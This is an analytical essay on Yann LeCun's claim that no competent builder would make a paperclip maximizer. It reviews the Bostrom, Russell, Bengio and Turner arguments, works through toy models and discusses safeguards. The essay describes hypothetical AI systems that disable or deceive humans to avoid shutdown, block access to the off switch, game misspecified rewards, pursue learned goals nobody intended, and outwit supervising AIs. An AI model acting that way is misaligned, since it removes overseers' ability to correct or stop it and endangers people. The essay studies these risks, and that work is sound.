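# Yann LeCun's Objection That Nobody Would Be Stupid Enough to Build a Paperclip Maximizer

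## The paperclip maximizer and what it was meant to show

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories, killing humanity as a side effect, without malice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made the story famous, and it became a standard example in arguments about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity by accident. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now chairs the company AMI Labs, rejects the story's premise because he thinks nobody competent would build such a machine. Whether his objection works depends a lot on what the story was meant to show, which people who use it disagree about.

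### Bostrom's paperclips

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) mentions paperclips twice, for different purposes. The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was clever in only one narrow domain.

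Bostrom first mentions paperclips in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. One is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have the overriding goal of serving humanity and feel no urge to revolt. It could also have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. At this point paperclips are only a placeholder for a goal no human would have, and Bostrom does not discuss where such a goal might come from.

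The resistance to change follows from an argument that Bostrom offers partly as reassurance. An agent with a clear top goal judges its options by its current goal, and by that standard, replacing the goal is nearly always a bad choice. So a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly, and a paperclip maximizer will not deliberately give up its goal of making paperclips.

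Later in the paper, Bostrom describes what could go wrong. The creators might build the machine to serve only themselves, or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake in designing its goal system. They could then end up with a superintelligence nobody wanted, which converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom also mentions a subtler failure, a false utopia that looks desirable to us now but has lost something essential to human flourishing. Still, he concludes that the overall risk is probably lowest if people build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons.

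In the paper, Bostrom does not say what the programmers were trying to build, or which error gave them a paperclip maximizer instead. He supplied a version of the missing step fifteen years later, when Ford (2018) asked him about the example for *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers. In his account, an AI runs a paperclip factory. It is not very smart at first, and the owner is pleased as it improves. Then it becomes smart enough to work out that taking control away from humans would yield even more paperclips.

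Bostrom told Ford that the paperclip maximizer was "a cartoon example" and a "stand-in for a wider category of possible failures". Almost any other goal could replace paperclips, if one thinks through what it would mean to maximize it fully. Bostrom was not predicting a literal paperclip factory, so pointing out that nobody needs that many paperclips does not refute his claim about the wider category. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, similarly reports that Bostrom wanted to dispel the science-fiction picture in which a hostile organization programs a machine to conquer the world. Bostrom was concerned about a powerful agent with no common sense.

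### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The reasoning behind the cartoon is in Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, which defends two theses.

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, a final goal being one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Because this definition is so narrow, Bostrom can grant the objection that a truly rational being would see that paperclips are worthless, and even that there are moral facts which motivate anyone who fully understands them. A machine could still be superb at planning while lacking whatever faculty such understanding requires.

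The thesis is about whether an AI could have paperclip-like goals, not how likely it is to have them. Bostrom notes that it also does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to install. But he adds that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

The second thesis, instrumental convergence, concerns instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they help with something else. Bostrom argues that some of these are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact, getting smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An agent can pursue all of these without having an instinct for them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier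 written of "AI drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading. He points out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, reduced the self-preservation case to a robot that fetches coffee. He put it to LeCun in a 2019 Facebook thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He modeled it as a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. There is some probability, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

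Russell gave no figures, but easy ones show the mechanism. Let delivered coffee be worth 1 and everything else 0, and let the human switch the robot off before delivery with probability 0.01. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

If it presses the button first, delivery is certain and its expected reward is 1. Its optimal plan is therefore to disable the human, even though its designers gave it no fear of death or wish for power. This would still be the optimal plan if the chance of shutdown were one in a billion, because neither pressing the button nor harming the human reduces its reward.

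Tony Zador, who had written the article under discussion with LeCun, objected to the assumption that pressing the button carries no risk. He argued that attacking humans is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button carries a probability *r* of losing the coffee, the expected reward falls to 1 − *r*, and pressing is the better choice only when *r* is below 0.01. Zador said an omnipotent robot could ignore retaliation, but it would also have endless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that he had only claimed what was optimal in the model as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Zador compared the murderous plan to answering "find X and Y that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is a solution but not a natural one.

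I think Russell wins the narrow point.

This simple model refutes the idea that a machine preserves itself only if somebody builds in a survival instinct. It does not establish how often real machines will face a similar situation.

### How strong the convergence is

Alexander Turner was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence when that thread appeared, and thought everyone in it had skipped a step. In *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner argues that the participants never chose a task environment to represent the real world or stated their beliefs about which objectives the agent might have. They needed to do both before they could debate the right question, which is how probable it is that seeking power is optimal. One toy environment with one reward cannot establish that probability.

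A theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2021 shows how much depends on the choice of environment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains it with an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room contains several states the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle those rewards favour entering a room as favour shutting down, roughly because a room has more states where the best reward might end up.

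Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, the agent now does best under most shuffles by going to Dreamland. If agents would go there, adding a Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. If a sophisticated agent would instead see Dreamland as shutdown under another name, then counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour.

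In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow starts from a gap in Bostrom's wording, which is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many projects, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, given the time it would take and the odds of failure. So he asks what a superintelligence, whom he calls Sia, would choose if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires.

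Random desires are equally likely to favour either of two options. When there are more options or a sequence of decisions, Gallow finds three biases. Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. These biases can be slight. In one example with three options, the probabilities are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

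Only the preservation of desires matches an item on Bostrom's list. Gallow shows that a bias toward further choices can work against self-preservation. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice each time she survives. All else equal, she will tend to play roulette, because it offers further choices. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would go as far as seeking permanent control over humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and fewer still seek that kind of control.

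Gallow's result and Russell's are compatible. Random desires cover every detail of the world, so Sia will almost always care, one way or the other, about what happens to the human. The coffee robot cares only about coffee, so a gain of 0.01 is enough to decide what it does. The paperclip maximizer likewise cares only about paperclips. Instrumental convergence therefore looks weak as a claim about minds in general but much stronger as a claim about powerful agents with one narrow goal. The next question is how a machine might come to have such a goal.

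### Two readings of the story

On the most familiar reading, people give the machine a bad goal. They tell it to make paperclips, and it does so without limit, as in the factory that Bostrom described to Ford. The objective is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out or misstates something its designers care about. Thorstad gives a small real example in which researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick at release. The system learned to stand the red brick on its end and let it fall.

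In another reading, nobody asks for paperclips. People aim at something else, and training produces a machine with an arbitrary goal. A trained system pursues its learned goal, which can differ from the training objective even when that objective is sound. Thorstad's example is an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also learned the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. In a later note at the top of his review, Turner warns against conflating the learned goal with the objective. He calls it a misconception to treat reward as specifying a goal, since reward often acts more like a setting for how strongly each piece of training data changes the system.

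Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and persistent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, said in 2022 that the intended lesson was the one about training. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI risk, records this clarification and the new name. The squiggles are molecular shapes, similar to tiny paperclips, that humans would consider almost worthless. The new name is less likely to mislead because a factory owner is unlikely to order such shapes.

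But Yudkowsky can speak only for his own version, and who came up with the example is disputed. The LessWrong entry traces it to a message that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists, in March 2003, the same year as Bostrom's paper. Earlier text of the entry, under the title *paperclip maximizer*, credited Bostrom, and so does Chen. Bostrom knew Yudkowsky's work, since the 2003 paper cites it on other points. Bostrom's intended lesson could concern either kind of failure, since both could count as a mistake "in designing its goal system." But Bostrom also warns that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it, and that warning fits a badly specified goal better.

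Any argument from the builders' competence depends on which reading is chosen. It is reasonable to ask who would be foolish enough to give the instruction if the instruction is what causes the trouble, but the builders may have given a sensible one if the trouble starts in training.

Thorstad accepts that both kinds of error occur but doubts that either would lead to catastrophe. For bad instructions, he uses Russell's example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives tumours to every living human to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. This is fair evidence that a modern system need not take instructions too literally. It is weaker evidence about learned goals, because it shows only what the model understands, and according to the orthogonality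 thesis a machine could understand morality perfectly well and still pursue something else. For learned goals, Thorstad argues instead that broad training leaves less room for stray goals and that many of the known examples, including the key collector, come from very simple systems.

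## LeCun's claim that no competent builder would make one

"Nobody would be stupid enough to build a paperclip maximizer" summarizes a view LeCun has expressed in several ways since at least 2016. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, reproduced an early version from Facebook. LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would need "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

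His fullest statement comes from the Facebook thread of September 2019, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, which concerned Russell's coffee robot. LeCun wrote that a builder would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent and very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. An open-ended objective is one that is never fully achieved, and safeguard terms are parts of an objective that penalise or forbid harmful behaviour. He added that a builder would have to be "rather incompetent" to leave no way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" whose engineers were brilliant enough to build a superintelligence and foolish enough to give it a moronic goal.

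When WIRED asked LeCun about Bostrom's paperclip example in a December 2023 interview, he again compared the missing safeguards to missing brakes on a powerful car. He has also called the fear that AI will turn the universe into paperclips "just insane". At a press event in Paris in June 2023, reported by Kahn (2023) in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, LeCun said humans are "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems that nobody has thoroughly tested in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep a system away from the outside world.

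### The objection as an argument

Together, these remarks make an argument with three premises:

1. The catastrophe needs a very powerful machine with an open-ended objective and no safeguards.
2. People able to build such a machine would see the danger and add safeguards.
3. If the safeguards were faulty, people would notice and correct them in time.

If all three are true, a paperclip catastrophe is very unlikely. LeCun needs the premise about correction because he accepts that builders make mistakes. In the 2019 debate he expected them "as with any new technology", and pointed out that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. He is confident because he expects people to fix such mistakes before they become catastrophic.

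Whether the catastrophe requires a complete absence of safeguards is a technical question. Most of the 2019 debate was over the claims about foresight and correction, which concern people and institutions.

Two other arguments against the paperclip story sound similar to LeCun's but do not depend on the builders' competence. One is that a superintelligence would see that its goal was absurd. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, considers a machine that is told to maximize human happiness and decides to put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip, even though its programmers protest that they never meant this. Loosemore argues that any superintelligence would know its reasoning was fallible, since its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. It could ignore the protest only by treating its conclusions as infallible,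 which contradicts what it knows about itself. He expects the machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many considerations at once, as human brains do, so that even the worst design would end up safe.

LeCun does not rely on the machine to correct itself. Discussing HAL, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he said that a powerful machine with an unconstrained objective will do damaging things to achieve it. His position here is stronger than Loosemore's. A paperclip maximizer could treat its beliefs about the strength of steel, or about its programmers' wishes, as uncertain and still have no goal of fulfilling those wishes. Loosemore's argument works better for a machine that already has the goal of checking with its programmers. Yudkowsky worried that such a machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve its plan, and Loosemore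 reasonably asks why a machine that has to ask first would rewire them before asking.

The other argument is that intelligence does not bring an urge to dominate. LeCun made it with the neuroscientist Tony Zador in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, the September 2019 article that started the Facebook debate. They argue that evolution gave animals a survival instinct, and that intelligence became tied to social dominance in our violent primate ancestors. AI did not evolve this way, so it can be intelligent without wanting to dominate. Orangutans, for example, are clever but live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

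This argument is a good answer to *The Terminator*. But LeCun and Zador also write that intelligence supplies the means to a goal and never the goal itself, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The paperclip maximizer has no urge to dominate either, since it seeks control only as an instrumental goal, to make more paperclips. LeCun replied in the debate that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, or else orangutans would try to dominate too. But orangutans do not pursue a single goal without limit. To rule out a machine that does, LeCun has to rely on builders having the good sense not to make one.

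### Would builders see the danger?

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who joined the thread, agreed that it would be odd to build a robot capable of killing people without teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. She also said that value alignment, or getting a machine's objectives to match human values, was "still a research challenge". Richard Mallah replied that Russell wanted aligned machines as much as she did. But he said there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

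The number of caveats matters because an objective can be dangerous without being moronic. Muehlhauser quotes Russell's general account of the problem, in which an objective mentions only some of the variables that the state of the world depends on. A system that optimizes this objective will often push the other variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

Suppose there are 100 things people care about and a careful team puts 99 of them into the objective. If the machine can gain even slightly on those 99 by sacrificing the one they forgot, nothing in the objective stops it. Nobody on the team has been unbelievably stupid, and the objective has plenty of safeguard terms. Russell says only that this will often happen, and some omissions would be harmless. Still, the example shows that competent builders must not only remember to include safeguards but also know which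 ones they have left out.

When Rossi asked why anyone would build machines not aligned with our values, Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time." He said AI textbooks assume that the objective is fixed and known, and engineers build on that assumption. One of his examples was software trained to label photographs with as few errors as possible, an objective that treats every mistake as equally bad. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer, and his friend as gorillas, which is much worse than mixing up two breeds of dog.

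His main example was social media, where platforms chose what to show people by maximizing click-throughs, the number of times users click on what they see. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that Facebook had stopped maximizing click-throughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. He added that it had also acted against clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over material sent directly by publishers.

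Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one. He said the platform was not very smart but was very powerful because it reached billions of users, and the company had still given it a bad objective. LeCun called the story "unremarkable" because people had noticed bad side effects and taken measures against them, as they do throughout society.

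Russell's example is strong evidence against the claim about foresight. Facebook's engineers were among the best in the field, and they gave a system with enormous reach an objective, clicks, that the company later abandoned. Clicks are easy to count and looked like a reasonable sign of what people wanted. LeCun could reply that people would take more care with a superintelligence than with a news feed. They probably would, but that only helps if they recognise how dangerous the system is when they choose its objective.

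In his reply, LeCun instead defends the claim that people correct their mistakes. His argument has to rest mostly on that claim once he accepts that good engineers choose bad objectives.

### Would they correct it in time?

LeCun argues that we can correct machines because humanity has had thousands of years of practice at correcting people. We teach children how to behave, and we pass laws that give adults a reason not to steal. He considers corporations and governments to be superhuman entities already, and we use laws to shape their objectives too. He thinks machines should be even easier to correct, because an engineer can directly rewrite what a machine is trying to achieve, while a law can only change a person's incentives from outside.

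He also admitted that the control of corporations and governments "occasionally fails, which is a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI." If our best example of controlling superhuman entities sometimes fails badly enough to threaten humanity, it is weak evidence that we will be able to control superintelligent machines.

Russell made the same objection using fossil-fuel companies. LeCun had written that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked who had designed climate change, which many people consider an existential or near-existential threat. Societies created corporations to maximize profit, without intending to endanger anyone. He said the fossil-fuel companies began planning for global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that outwitted the rest of the human race. The companies lost the academic argument but kept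 burning carbon.

Russell connected this to what economists call externalities, costs that a decision-maker imposes on others and leaves out of its own accounts. Pollution is a fairly easy case, because a government can measure and tax it, unless the polluter is too powerful. The harm from a system that manipulates what people believe and want is much harder to price. Correction therefore requires someone able to measure the damage and overrule those who profit from it, as well as a willingness to fix things.

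The comparison is limited because an oil company consists of people, many of whom understood the harm and had money at stake, so its conduct is better evidence of greed than of bad engineering. No one has shown that a machine would lobby as an oil company does, either. But LeCun himself offered corporations as a model for controlling AI, and in the case of oil, people spotted the problem decades ago and still have not fixed it.

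Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, mediated the thread. He agreed with LeCun that people have much more control over a machine's objective than over a human's, and he was fairly hopeful that researchers could solve the alignment problem. But two of his worries would remain even if most AI developers were careful and competent.

One of Bengio's objections was that "humans can easily do stupid things." Even if good safeguards exist, someone may leave them out through carelessness or, more likely in his view, greed for power. LeCun's car analogy is about what a sensible manufacturer would do, but his conclusion holds only if everyone able to build such a machine is sensible. This becomes less likely as more people acquire the ability. Laws can help, as they do with cars, but Bengio argued that somebody has to make and enforce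 them.

Bengio also worried that people would have less time and warning to react to a bad objective. When only weak humans were involved, he wrote, the damage from bad laws or objectives was limited and local. More powerful and intelligent agents are better at exploiting gaps in their objectives, and each gap can do more harm. Facebook could spend years learning that clicks were a poor objective because society survived the mistake and the software did nothing to stop the company from choosing another.

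Bengio suspected that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the alignment problem, he suggested, while Russell was not. These were Bengio's figures and not LeCun's, but they show what is at stake. If the remaining 0.1 per cent meant the death of all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be

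0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000.

Someone could therefore agree with LeCun that catastrophe is very unlikely and still want a great deal of work on preventing it.

LeCun also suggested what people could do if the safeguards failed. They could physically attack a superintelligent machine, and he pointed out that a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. They could also build a second AI solely to neutralize the first, and he argued that the specialist would win every time if the two had similar computing power. In 2016 he put this proposal inside tags marked "not being really serious", but in 2019 he made it in earnest and compared such systems to a police force with jurisdiction only over other AIs.

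The police would need good objectives too. Bengio took Russell's worry to be that defensive robots would carry weapons and could be misaligned themselves. When Bengio raised the possibility that a very intelligent system might foil attempts to set its objectives, LeCun suggested using a similarly powerful AI to set them. He likened this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network (the generator) produces outputs such as images and another (the discriminator) learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator keeps optimizing against it, the generator finds a kind of output that the discriminator classifies as real and produces it over and over. An AI supervisor with a fixed blind spot could fail in a similar way. Bengio saw this as a reason for more research and did not think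 it made the task hopeless.

### Where the two sides part

Towards the end of the 2019 debate, LeCun listed what he thought both sides might accept:

- Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives.
- Objectives must therefore be open to change.
- People must change them whenever bad effects emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train the finer points of an objective through simple interaction, much as parents teach children, without reprogramming the machine.

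He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad, "(somehow) un-modifiable" objective and enough power to threaten humanity's existence.

Russell's main concern is that a machine with a fixed goal has reason to resist any change to it, as Bostrom argued. A builder could install a working mechanism for changing the objective and later find that the machine had disabled it. With the word "somehow", LeCun passes over this concern and writes as if an objective that nobody can change would be a separate mistake by the builder.

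LeCun's best answer was that nobody yet knew how to build such a machine. He said the AI systems of 2019 learned to optimize an objective during training and then carried out their task without regard to it, so they could not spontaneously come up with new ways to pursue it. Until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he thought the discussion was like "arguing about the sex of angels." Russell replied that his concern applied to any system that optimizes a fixed, known objective, and that we can see this could be a problem without knowing how future machines will get better at it.

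### Jet engines and second chances

LeCun often uses aircraft to explain why he expects correction to work. He told Kahn that discussing AI safety in 2023 was like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he took Yudkowsky to be warning that a superintelligence built slightly wrong would escape human control as soon as it was switched on. He compared this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people in it and hope that it did not blow up. In reality, airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning.

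TIME added an editor's note to his answer, saying that this process of trial and error had cost thousands of passengers their lives.

Flying did become very safe, so the note does not refute LeCun. But the analogy leaves out that people died in aircraft that manufacturers had tested, because some faults appeared only in service. Engineers could investigate a crash and learn from it because it killed only the people on one plane. In the paperclip maximizer story, nobody is left to investigate the accident. The analogy therefore holds only if the dangerous faults show up in weaker systems or in sandboxes, where people can survive them and learn from them.

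In April 2023, LeCun and Yudkowsky argued on Twitter over whether there would be such warnings. Yudkowsky expects that an AI could go very quickly from modest ability to vast superiority, which is called a hard takeoff. LeCun called this "utterly impossible". *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* records the reaction of Achiam, another AI researcher, on 25 April. Achiam also thought a hard takeoff extremely unlikely, largely on physical grounds, but said that declaring it utterly impossible was about "the least genre-savvy thing you can do." He was joking about disaster films, but his objection was serious, because a low probability of a hard takeoff is much less reassuring than zero if people will get only one chance.

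LeCun again pointed to corporate law as proof that people can manage superhuman entities. Yudkowsky doubted that corporations are superhuman in the relevant way, saying it was not clear that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect. There is some support for this in chess, where Garry Kasparov in 1999 beat a team of thousands of people who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players. Large groups far outperform individuals at work they can divide up, such as building cars, so LeCun's comparison has some merit. But a company looking for a legal loophole is only about as clever as its cleverest lawyers, and the government can hire lawyers too. Lawmakers have no experience regulating something that can out-think all of them.

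LeCun accused Yudkowsky of hurting people by scaremongering, and Yudkowsky brought up Facebook's effects on depressed teenagers. Around the same time, LeCun wrote that, at worst, researchers would find no good way to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them. This assumes that every developer would recognise the failure and hold back, despite the commercial pressure that Mallah had described and the greed that worried Bengio.

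LeCun took a similar position later in 2023, when he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in public. According to *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on the event, LeCun suggested that AI posed no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. The commentary compares this to fires, which seldom spread through a modern city because of fire codes and the fire department. An observer can truthfully say that fires seldom spread, but the fire chief still has to think about them constantly. LeCun's prediction might likewise be right only because other people take the risk seriously.

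LeCun still argues that problems can be corrected. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the 2026 VivaTech conference in Paris, he dismissed doomsday security scenarios by pointing out that email had brought spam and scams, and people fixed those too. Spam shows how correction usually works. Spammers keep finding ways around the filters and engineers keep improving the filters, which is good enough because a message that gets through rarely does much harm.

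## Whether safeguards can be written into a machine's objective

LeCun's argument assumes that a paperclip catastrophe could happen only if the machine had no safeguards, so adding some would prevent it. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he said that "simple terms in the objective" would easily avoid the behaviour Russell was worried about. Russell's coffee robot example is simple enough that we can check this claim with arithmetic.

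### Penalties

With a 0.01 chance of being switched off, the robot expects a reward of 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it disables the human. The simplest safeguard term is a penalty *c* for disabling a human, which changes the value of that plan to

1 − *c*.

The robot now attacks only if *c* is below 0.01. A builder who adds this single term and sets *c* at 1,000 has removed the danger Russell described, so LeCun is right about this case.

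But the robot can still gain 0.01 by making sure it stays on. Suppose it can also block the corridor that leads to the switch, losing 0.001 for the time this takes but incurring no penalty. That plan is worth 0.999, so the robot blocks the corridor. Zador's forcefield around the off switch is the same kind of plan. The builder can penalise blocking corridors too, but the robot might then hide the switch or persuade the human to go for a walk.

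Each penalty removes one plan, and the robot switches to the best one left. To be safe, the builder has to penalise every harmful plan that would reduce the robot's score by less than 0.01. A good engineer can probably do this for a tray on wheels, because it cannot do much. A superintelligence would have far more plans available, including some its builders had never thought of.

A builder could try to remove the motive instead, by also giving the robot a reward of 1 if someone switches it off. Leaving the human alone is then worth 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, so the robot gains nothing by interfering. But if it sometimes spills the coffee, so that its expected reward from trying to deliver it is only 0.9, being switched off is the surest way to get 1, and the robot has a reason to provoke the human into doing it. To avoid this, the builder has to match the shutdown reward to the reward the robot would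 otherwise expect, which is easy in a toy model but hard outside one.

### A machine that is unsure of its objective

LeCun's answer to unforeseen harms was to make part of the objective trainable. Bengio also hoped that machines that learned values would handle surprises better than machines that followed hard rules. Russell saw "no hope" of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine, so he proposed a bigger change, which was to build machines that are uncertain about their objective. Such a machine should be "minimally invasive", meaning it leaves alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear.

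Suppose the coffee robot has no rule about corridors but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that blocking one would do harm equal to losing ten coffees. Ignoring the small cost in time, blocking the corridor is worth

1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5,

which is much worse than 0.99. The robot leaves the corridor clear although nobody told it to. It also has a reason to let people switch it off. If someone reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot's plan is bad by the standard it is trying to meet. A robot with a fixed objective has no such doubt and treats the person as an obstacle.

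The protection depends on how much doubt the robot has. If it puts the chance of harm below one in a thousand, the expected loss falls below 0.01 and the robot blocks the corridor. Russell's proposal therefore needs a machine with reasonable beliefs about what people might care about, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that in a superintelligence. Still, the proposal handles a builder's ignorance better than a list of penalties does, because an uncertain machine may avoid causing a harm that the builder forgot to list.

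Russell's machine also has a reason to let people change its objective, which LeCun's plan for correcting mistakes depends on.

### Goals that end

LeCun also pointed out that the robot's self-preservation "instinct" disappears once it has brought the coffee, and you can then turn it off. The paperclip maximizer never reaches this point because there are always more paperclips to make. Perhaps builders can avoid this problem by not giving machines open-ended objectives.

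LeCun made a related argument in a tweet quoted in *Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs*. In it, "doomers" worry that a machine designed to maximize utility will inevitably diverge, meaning that something will grow without limit. Engineers tell them to calm down, because they only design machines that minimize costs, and "Cost functions have a lower bound at zero."

A lower bound on the cost does not by itself limit what the machine does. The coffee robot can use costs just as well, with a cost of 1 if the coffee fails to arrive and 0 if it does. Leaving the human alone has an expected cost of 0.01 and disabling the human has an expected cost of 0, so the robot makes the same choice as before. Even a paperclip maximizer can have a cost with a lower bound of zero. If *n* is the number of paperclips, let the cost be

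1 / (1 + *n*).

If a cost falls with every paperclip and never reaches zero, minimizing it means making as many paperclips as possible. The commentary beneath LeCun's tweet says that many practical objectives also cannot reach zero, because they involve trade-offs or limited resources. A machine still trying to reduce such a cost has the usual instrumental reasons to acquire more resources.

Bostrom had already argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even a goal with a clear end might not make a machine stop. He gave the example of a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has apparently made them all, it can keep working to become more certain that it has counted correctly. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, makes the same argument with ten paperclips.

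Suppose success is worth 1, and the machine is 99.9999 per cent sure that there are a million paperclips. Another check would make it 99.99999 per cent sure. The check is worth

0.9999999 − 0.999999 = 0.0000009.

A machine told to make a modest number of paperclips gains very little by checking its count again, but if checking has no downside, it is better than doing nothing. The same is true of each further check and of building better instruments to check with, so the machine could end up turning the Earth into equipment for counting paperclips.

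Now charge the machine 0.000001 for each check. The next one costs more than it is worth, so the machine stops.

This helps LeCun's case a lot. The runaway counting happens only if effort carries no penalty, and engineers seldom ignore effort, since electricity and time cost money. The reading-group guide also mentions short time horizons and goals that are easy to fulfil as ways to make large investments in infrastructure less attractive. Bostrom's argument still shows that a goal that can be completed is not enough. The builder must also penalize effort and set the penalty at the right level. The penalty of 0.000001 that stops the counting would not stop the coffee robot, which gains 10,000 times as much by disabling the human.

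The penalty also has to cover everything the machine causes. A participant in the reading group suggested limiting the energy a machine could use, counting all activity under its control, but said only that this would be done "somehow". The limit fails if the machine can get a second machine to do the checking and the second machine's electricity isn't counted.

Another participant thought this was too pessimistic. They argued that you could tell the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world, and that a machine able to understand the part about paperclips should also understand the part about disturbing the world. This is a fair reply to the worry that a superintelligence would misunderstand plain English. But the builder also has to make the machine pursue the whole instruction, and a count of paperclips is much easier to define than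 a disturbance. Making ten paperclips disturbs the world a little, so someone has to decide which changes matter.

Even a perfect stopping rule would leave two problems. The coffee robot is dangerous before it delivers the coffee, and LeCun's point about its instinct disappearing applies only afterward. Many useful jobs also have no end. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, lists industrial process control among its intended applications, and a chemical plant needs controlling for as long as it runs.

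### Safeguards that training does not instil

So far the machine has pursued whatever objective its builders wrote. On Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip story, it might not.

A robot trained with a heavy penalty for knocking people over could learn only to avoid tall, upright shapes if everyone it met in training was a standing adult. It could then run over a crawling baby, even though the penalty was correct and the builders applied it every time. Making the penalty larger would not help, since the robot already behaved perfectly in training.

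Bengio thinks this is normal for modern AI. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that he compared training an AI to raising a baby tiger, which may or may not grow up to be dangerous. People choose the AI's experiences, but no engineer decides how it will react in each situation, so AIs end up with "goals that we did not put in".

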